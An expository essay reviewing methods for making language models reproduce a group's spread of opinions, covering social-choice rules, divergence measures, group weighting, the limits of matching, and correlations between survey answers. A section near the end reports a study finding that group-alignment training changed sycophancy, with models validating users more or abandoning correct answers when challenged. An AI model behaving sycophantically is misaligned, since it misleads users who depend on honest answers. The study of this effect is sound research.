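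Gibbard called the hat scheme unattractive, and considered all the lotteries his theorem allows "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions. Part of the problem follows from one of his corollaries. A strategy-proof rule for three or more options can avoid ever producing a lottery that everyone likes less than some alternative only if a single fixed dictator decides everything.

The conflict appears in the earlier policy example, where 45% of the group want a reply that supports the policy, 45% want one that opposes it and 10% want a compromise. Suppose that people on both sides value their first choice at 1, the compromise at 0.6 and the opposite view at 0. A model that matches the group's first choices gives each side an expected value of 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.51, so both sides would prefer a model that always gives the compromise. The 10% whose first choice is the compromise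 would prefer it too, but that model's replies would be a very inaccurate description of what the group thinks.

Random dictatorship also ignores how strongly people feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that total welfare under random dictatorship can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. The worst cases arise when most people have a weak preference and a few have a very strong opposite one. The loss was limited in the paper's four datasets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies.

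Strategy-proofness only protects against misreporting by people who want their own favourite answer to appear as often as possible. Some people may care instead about a language model's overall distribution of answers. For example, the second group in the original example might want 60% of the model's answers to be "no". Its honest report produces only 35%, but it could raise that to 55% by claiming to be unanimous for "no".

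### Giving the majority answer

The alternative is to give the most common answer every time. In the population split 90/10 between the two groups, a model that always says "yes" agrees with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while a model that matches the population agrees only 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. Matching raises the minority group's rate of agreement only from 40% to 43%, and lowers the majority group's from 90% to 78%. The 15% of people who would answer "no" gain the most from matching, because a model that always says "yes" never gives their answer.

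Majority rule is also unstable when opinion is nearly even. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that under unregularised RLHF or Nash learning, a tiny shift in opinion can then switch the output entirely from one answer to the other. Under random dictatorship, the output would barely change.

With two answers, majority voting is strategy-proof. Brandt, Lederer and Romen point out in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that with three or more answers, Gibbard's theorem rules out any strategy-proof method that always picks an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote.

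*Algorithmic Impact* finds that RLHF on pooled choices has the same average effect on welfare as following a randomly drawn labeller. The apparent conflict with Kim and colleagues comes from the last step, where the model in *Algorithmic Impact* chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, while Kim and colleagues' version maximises the reward.

Kim and colleagues prefer proportional output but can't read first-choice shares directly from pairwise comparisons, so their method works out which population shares are consistent with the comparisons and chooses an output close to them. The range of possible shares can be wide. Anyone who ranks a reply first also prefers it to every other reply, so its first-choice share can't exceed its lowest pairwise share. In the policy example, this limits support and opposition to 45% each and the compromise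 to 55%. Since support and opposition together account for at most 90% of first choices, the share of people who rank the compromise first could be anywhere from 10% to 55%.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer can minimise the largest divergence from any group instead of the average divergence. For forward KL, the result is still a linear pool, but with different weights. The largest divergence equals the highest weighted average of the divergences over all possible weights. Forward KL is convex in Q and the average is linear in the weights, so the order of minimising and maximising doesn't matter. For any given weights, the linear pool achieves the lowest average, which is the groups' JS divergence under those weights. The worst-group target is therefore the linear pool with the weights that make this JS divergence largest.

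For the two groups in the example, those weights are about 53% and 47%, regardless of the groups' real sizes. The table compares the rules when the population is split 90/10.

| Rule | "Yes" | Forward KL, majority group | Forward KL, minority group | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority answer | 100% | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Lowest average total variation | 90% | 0 | 0.751 | 0.075 |
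| Logarithmic pool | 87% | 0.003 | 0.624 | 0.065 |
| Linear pool | 85% | 0.011 | 0.530 | 0.063 |
| Linear pool, no group above 0.300 | 76% | 0.062 | 0.300 | 0.086 |
| Lowest worst-group divergence | 67% | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 |

The worst-group rule can give a tiny group a lot of influence. If the minority group were 1% of the population and answered (0.01, 0.99), the linear pool would be 89% "yes" but the worst-group target only 42%. Sampling error makes this worse, because a group may look worst off only because it has the fewest respondents.

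A softer version, used in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025), subtracts a KL penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values, which stops all the weight from collapsing onto one group. As with the KL penalty in preference training, the algebra makes each group's new weight proportional to its starting weight times exp(loss/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the model currently matches the linear pool in the table and λ is 0.2, the minority group's weight rises from 10% to about 60% for the next update. A very large λ leaves it near 10%.

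A developer can also cap each group's divergence and minimise the average subject to that cap, as in the table's fifth row. *Algorithmic Impact* analyses the equivalent rule for welfare, which sets a minimum for each person, and proves that it amounts to giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below the minimum. In the table, capping the divergence at 0.300 has the same effect as treating the minority group as 27% of the population. The paper tested such minimums on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies. Without a minimum, the model left some of them worse off than random choices would have. The minimum prevented this, but stricter minimums lowered average welfare more.

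### Who sets the weights

Population weights count every person equally. Equal weights count every group equally, so the result depends on how the developer defines the groups. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two increases its influence without any change in opinion. If the developer divided the first group in the original example into two identical halves, the equally weighted pool would rise from 65% to 73% "yes". The same split would not change the result under population weights or the worst-group rule. However, population weights require groups that don't overlap, so a developer can't simply add up results for women, young people and Catholics.

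Many training sets have group weights that nobody chose. If a developer trains one unconditional model on individual answers with cross-entropy, each group's weight is its share of the examples. If 70% of the examples came from the first group, the target would be 75% "yes", even if the groups were equally large in the population. *Algorithmic Impact* notes that in RLHF, too, the choice of labellers already fixes the weights. Stating the weights openly lets people challenge them, but *Algorithmic Impact* acknowledges that explicit weights also concentrate power in whoever sets them, and it leaves open who that should be.

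The choice can matter more than the quality of training. With only these two groups, a developer could set the linear pool anywhere from 40% to 90% "yes" by changing the weights, and a well-trained model would have almost zero divergence from any of those targets.

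## Whether a small divergence is a good goal

A small divergence from a target distribution is only worth having if the model ought to reproduce that target. The argument that it ought to has four premises:

1. The question has no single correct answer.
2. The group is the right one for the model to represent.
3. The group's measured answers express its considered judgement.
4. Giving each answer in proportion to its share is a fair way to represent the group.

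If all four premises are true, a model that gives each answer as often as the group does represents the group fairly, and a divergence measures how far a model falls short of that. Sorensen and colleagues offer broader reasons for wanting models to reflect disagreement. Preference training usually fits a model to the average preference and treats the variation as noise, whereas many societies value pluralism for its own sake. They add that unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. These reasons support preserving disagreement in some form, but they don't favour matching over other ways of doing so, so the case for matching depends on the four premises.

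### Questions that have a correct answer

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) gives an example, based on a 2022 survey of American adults, in which 80% believe Earth is round, 10% believe it is flat and 10% are not sure. A model that matched these shares would tell one user in ten that Earth is flat.

The share of a group that predicts an event can differ from the event's probability even when nobody is misinformed. Suppose 100 people know that a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and each has to predict the next toss. Heads is the best guess for each of them, so all 100 say heads. A model that matched the group would give heads a probability of 100% instead of 60%.

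Wagner and Abend also object to work by Baan and colleagues (2022), who define a model as calibrated if its probabilities equal the shares of annotators choosing each label. This confuses a label's popularity with its chance of being correct. Wagner and Abend make a similar complaint about the benchmark by Meister and colleagues, but it is weaker because the benchmark's questions concern opinions and reading tastes, so the model should predict the shares themselves.

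A developer could match only on questions without a correct answer, but these are not always easy to identify. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. Under that definition, a question about the shape of Earth has a correct answer. A question in Suh and colleagues' training data, about women losing jobs to men who are no better qualified, is harder to classify. How often this happens is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows precisely, but people's answers probably mix beliefs about it with political attitudes. A developer who trains on a whole survey will teach the model some factual beliefs as though they were matters of taste.

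### Whose judgement, and how considered

A researcher who simulates a survey of Kenyan voters knows which group to match. Sorensen and colleagues ask what the target population would be for a general-purpose chatbot, and they point out that many open-ended requests have no data on how often people would give each response. A developer could use the population of the user's country, but survey data can't show that a country is a better choice than a town, a religion or the whole world.

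Some groups also hold harmful views. Suppose that 55% of a group wants to deny a minority a basic right, 30% opposes this and 15% is undecided. A matched model would argue for denying the right in more than half of its conversations. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest restricting the model to a range of reasonable answers. If the developer removes the majority's answer here and rescales the others, the model's distribution becomes (0, 0.67, 0.33). Its total variation distance from the group is 0.55 and its forward KL is infinite. The filter may well be justified, but the developer has to justify it on grounds other than the survey and has given up the goal of a small divergence. According to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026), matching is useful for social simulation but may amplify existing biases in normative settings.

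Survey answers may also not be people's considered judgements. If 60% of a group firmly believes yes and 40% no, nobody's answer changes when a pollster asks again. If everyone is unsure and says yes with a probability of 0.6 each time, 48% of them change their answer. A single survey gives the same distribution for both groups. Wu and Bodhwani note that repeated observations can separate disagreement between people from changes within one person, and that shares also depend on the question's wording, the order of the answers and the date. If a small change of wording moves "yes" from 60% to 50%, every model is at least 5 percentage points away from one of the two results.

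A defender of matching can reply that an imperfect survey is still better evidence of what people think than a developer's intuition, and that pollsters can ask people again after they have had time to reflect. This is a good reply to the complaint about measurement, but the argument for matching also needs the claim that a view's popularity should determine how often a model expresses it. Wu and Bodhwani treat what people think and what a model should say as separate questions. A model that estimates public opinion should preserve the share of people who hold each view, while a tool for public deliberation might emphasise neglected arguments.

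### One user sees one answer

The main argument for aiming for a small divergence is fairness, because a matched model gives every member of the group the same chance of having their view expressed. This argument is stronger when a model has many users. If 60% of a group holds one view and 40% holds another, a chatbot that gives the majority view to all of its million users pushes them all in the same direction, whereas a matched model would give the other view to 400,000 of them.

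However, this fairness exists only across users. Wagner and Abend argue that sampling hides the disagreement it is supposed to represent, because each user hears one position, stated with full confidence. This is a problem even if every position is legitimate. On the newspaper question, a tenth of users would hear only that the local paper deserves no trust at all, without learning from the reply that 90% of the group disagrees. A user would need about 12 separate conversations, on average, to hear all four answers.

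Wagner and Abend instead prefer a single reply that describes the spread of views. Chatbots already tend towards this, as Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They put 434 short questions on controversial topics to versions of Llama-2-7B and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4 then classified every answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most answers from the base model took one side, while most from the chat version presented both. The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long. They were more alike too, as any two answers to the same question shared 36% of their word stems, compared with 17% for the base model.

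Chat training therefore reduced the variety between answers and increased the variety within each answer. On a second set of questions, Lake and colleagues found that when a base-model answer contained information missing from the chat model's answer, the base-model answer was usually unhelpful. This suggests that chat training removed little of value, although GPT-4 made these judgements too.

The same change would be a failure if measured by a divergence. If a group splits 60/40 between yes and no, and the model always presents both sides, its answers don't overlap with the group's, so the total variation distance is 1, the worst possible value.

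Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked people whether they felt represented by such replies. Each of the 1,208 US participants wrote their views on three of 60 questions and rated how well eight models' replies represented those views. The researchers grouped participants by which of one another's statements they agreed with. They counted a viewpoint as covered if its group gave the reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

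The models covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints on average. A reply that fully represented one viewpoint and no other would cover 16.9%, so a matched model that expressed one view at a time could cover no more than that in a single reply. The comparison is similar if larger groups count for more. On gun control there were six viewpoints, and 61% of participants supported the largest. If a mixed position had 5% and the other four had 8.5% each, a matched model's reply would represent 40% of people on average. Always giving the majority view would represent 61%, and a reply that also covered the mixed position would represent 66%.

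Real summaries are much less complete than the ideal. The models' average coverage, weighted by group size, was 0.48. A hypothetical model that perfectly represented only the largest group on each question would score 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that baseline. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups may be noisier, which would make the threshold harder to reach. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer views once a user reveals their own belief.

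Summaries can create false balance as well. Lake and colleagues used a question about dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and a reply that presents both sides of it is no better than "no". Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. A developer can then use a divergence to compare the percentages that the model states with the group's real shares. A small divergence would mean that the model describes people accurately, and the model doesn't have to express any view at random. Models' stated percentages are still often inaccurate, but Wagner and Abend argue that developers can improve them through ordinary training without changing what the model asserts.

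### The same verdict for different reasons

Even where matching is appropriate, a low divergence shows a match only on the answers that researchers recorded, which usually leave out people's reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' judgements of 500 short moral cases, 100 from each of five areas. Three annotators judged each case, and in three of the areas they also chose their reasons from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the annotators' majority verdict in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, though matching a majority is somewhat easier than matching one person.

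The reasons differed more. In one area, excuses for not doing a duty, people most often classified the excuse as irrelevant to the duty (37.9%), whereas these three models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). In one case, a driver refuses to pay a toll on the grounds that they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, while every model called it morally wrong. If the driver had said that the car was borrowed, those two annotators' reason would still apply but the models' would not. Two judges can therefore agree on every case in a test and disagree on the next one.

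The study is limited as evidence about divergences. It measured agreement with majority verdicts, not with the distribution of verdicts. All the annotations came from a pool of five people with a broadly Central European background, so one person's habits could noticeably affect the totals. People also disagreed about reasons. Pairs of annotators chose the same category for an excuse 63% of the time, compared with 54% for pairs of a person and a model (including four open models). Individual mismatches are therefore only somewhat more common between people and models than among people, but the models' preference for "morally wrong" is systematic. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar result for decisions in organisations. In one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely their decision processes matched the organisation's.

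### Small errors that matter

A model can omit an answer that a tenth of the group gives and still have a total variation distance of only 0.1, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting separately whether a model keeps every credible minority answer. They also describe a measure by Chae and colleagues (2026) of whether a model understates the differences between countries, for example by giving every country the same shares, or exaggerates them.

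### How one person's answers go together

Nearly all the scores in this field compare one question at a time. Suppose that half of a group is satisfied with life and happy, and the other half is neither. A model that matches the shares for each question but answers them independently would produce these combinations:

| Combination | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and happy | 50% | 25% |
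| Satisfied but unhappy | 0% | 25% |
| Dissatisfied but happy | 0% | 25% |
| Dissatisfied and unhappy | 50% | 25% |

The divergence is zero on both questions, yet half of the simulated people have combinations of answers that no real person gave. For a model of this kind, the forward KL over complete sets of answers is

Σⱼ H(Pⱼ) − H(P)

where Pⱼ is the distribution for question j and P is the distribution over combinations. The formula follows from splitting the logarithm in the KL divergence, since the model's log probability for a combination is the sum of its log probabilities for the separate answers. Here the divergence is 0.693 + 0.693 − 0.693 = 0.693 nats. It is zero only if people's answers to the different questions really are independent.

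Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, found the same problem in real surveys. One of their tests used an international survey in which teachers report how confident they are in the classroom. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on teachers from countries not in the training data. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer related questions. It is 0 if the answers are independent, and its maximum is 1.

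| Method | JS, single questions | JS, sets of related answers | Error in Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.069 | 0.309 | 0.786 |
| Training on separate questions | 0.012 | 0.150 | 0.772 |
| Answering in sequence | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| Full-respondent method | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

The full-respondent method and training on separate questions scored the same on single questions, but their scores on sets of answers differed by a factor of more than ten. Training on separate questions barely improved Cronbach's alpha over no training.

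The full-respondent method trains one model to predict the shares for each question and another to answer a whole questionnaire, using its own earlier answers as input. The second model generates candidate questionnaires, and the method reweights them, as in generative distributional control, until the shares match the first model's predictions. Huang and colleagues tested two models on two surveys, with new questions, new countries or both, and the full-respondent method was best on sets of answers in all 12 settings. It requires complete questionnaires from real people, but in one test 1,000 questionnaires were enough to cut the error on sets of answers from 0.042 to 0.022.

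Showing a model its earlier answers does not guarantee a coherent population. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) points out that separately specified conditional probabilities may not fit any single joint distribution, so the order in which a model answers can change the result.

A model that matches a group's answers to single questions more closely can even be worse at reproducing the correlations between questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, which used 193 World Values Survey questions, OpinionGPT was closer than persona prompts to ten demographic groups' answers on single questions, but the persona prompts reproduced the correlations slightly better. Neither came close to the human correlations. These correlations were between group averages, so they show, for example, whether groups that trust the police more also tend to be more religious,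 not whether individuals who trust the police more tend to be. A model could therefore pass this test and still fail the one that Huang and colleagues used.

Language models also face strong competition here from much simpler methods. A Gaussian copula is a statistical model that combines each question's shares with the correlations between questions. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found it matched the best language-model respondents, according to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) treats the copula as a key baseline, since a language model that can't beat it adds nothing to the correlations in the human data. But a copula needs those data, so it can't simulate answers to questions that nobody has asked.

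### Side effects on other questions

Training a model to match a group can also change its behaviour on unrelated prompts. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* tested this with four open models and 13 US groups. The researchers rewrote survey questions as chat messages and generated replies that argued for each answer. They then trained the models to give the group's most common answer, by fine-tuning on those replies or by DPO. Including models given only a one-line persona prompt, they tested 156 versions.

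DPO worked as intended on new survey questions. Where groups' most common answers differed, models gave their own group's answer 41% of the time, up from 29%. The researchers then gave the models prompts that named no group. Some were Reddit posts by people the community had judged to be in the wrong, and others were factual questions where the user stated a false belief or challenged a correct answer.

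The training made the models more sycophantic in some ways and less in others. DPO training on Democrats' answers made three of the four base models more validating towards the people who wrote the Reddit posts, while training on Republicans' answers made all four less validating. The models trained on Democrats' answers also abandoned fewer correct answers when a user challenged them. An average could hide these changes because different measures often moved in opposite directions. Nine of the 52 versions trained with DPO looked almost unchanged on average, even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation.

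Fine-tuning had larger effects on style, making all 52 versions more direct by over a point on a five-point scale. This probably has little to do with the groups' opinions, since the training replies had to argue for one view without hedging. Some of the other changes may reflect moral views that the model learned from the survey answers rather than a change in sycophancy. The researchers trained each version only once. They also used the most common answer instead of the full distribution, so the results don't show what matching the full distribution would do. Still, the results show that a model can match a group well on survey questions even when its other behaviour has changed.

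### Surveys, annotators and advice

Most of the objections to matching don't apply when the goal is to simulate a survey. A simulated poll about the shape of Earth should include the 10% who think it is flat. The researcher has already chosen the group, and nobody mistakes a single sampled answer for advice. Unstable or ill-considered answers belong in the simulation because real respondents would give them too. The serious risks are that the simulation misses minorities, understates differences between groups or produces implausible combinations of answers. How much the combinations matter depends on the analysis. Someone who only wants the national share giving each answer to one question can ignore them, but a shop choosing a price needs to know whether the customers who would pay more are also the ones who buy often.

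Matching a model's outputs to annotators' judgements is useful if the aim is to predict how people will react. If three annotators in ten call a joke hateful, a model that predicts 30% has captured how many people object to it. Using that figure as the chance that the joke breaks a platform's rules repeats the mistake of treating popularity as probability. The choice of annotators also matters, because the people a post targets may be a small minority of the panel. It also matters whether the same people object each time, which the shares don't show. If a fifth of annotators object to each of a hundred posts, they could be the same people every time or different ones.

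All four premises are in doubt when a chatbot advises the public. Many questions are partly factual, the right group is unclear, popular views can be harmful, and each user sees only one reply. Reasons also matter more, since users may apply them to new situations. Side effects such as sycophancy affect people directly. A developer would usually do better to have the model describe the range of views, with the correct share of people holding each where data exist, and to use a divergence to check those shares.

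Some requests can't be answered with a summary. A story about a nurse needs a particular nurse, and readers won't take the character's gender as a claim about all nurses. Sampling the gender makes sense here, because always choosing a woman would repeat a stereotype. But the developer still has to choose between the real proportions in the profession and an even split. Jiang and colleagues trained models towards both targets, and a low divergence from either doesn't show which one to choose.
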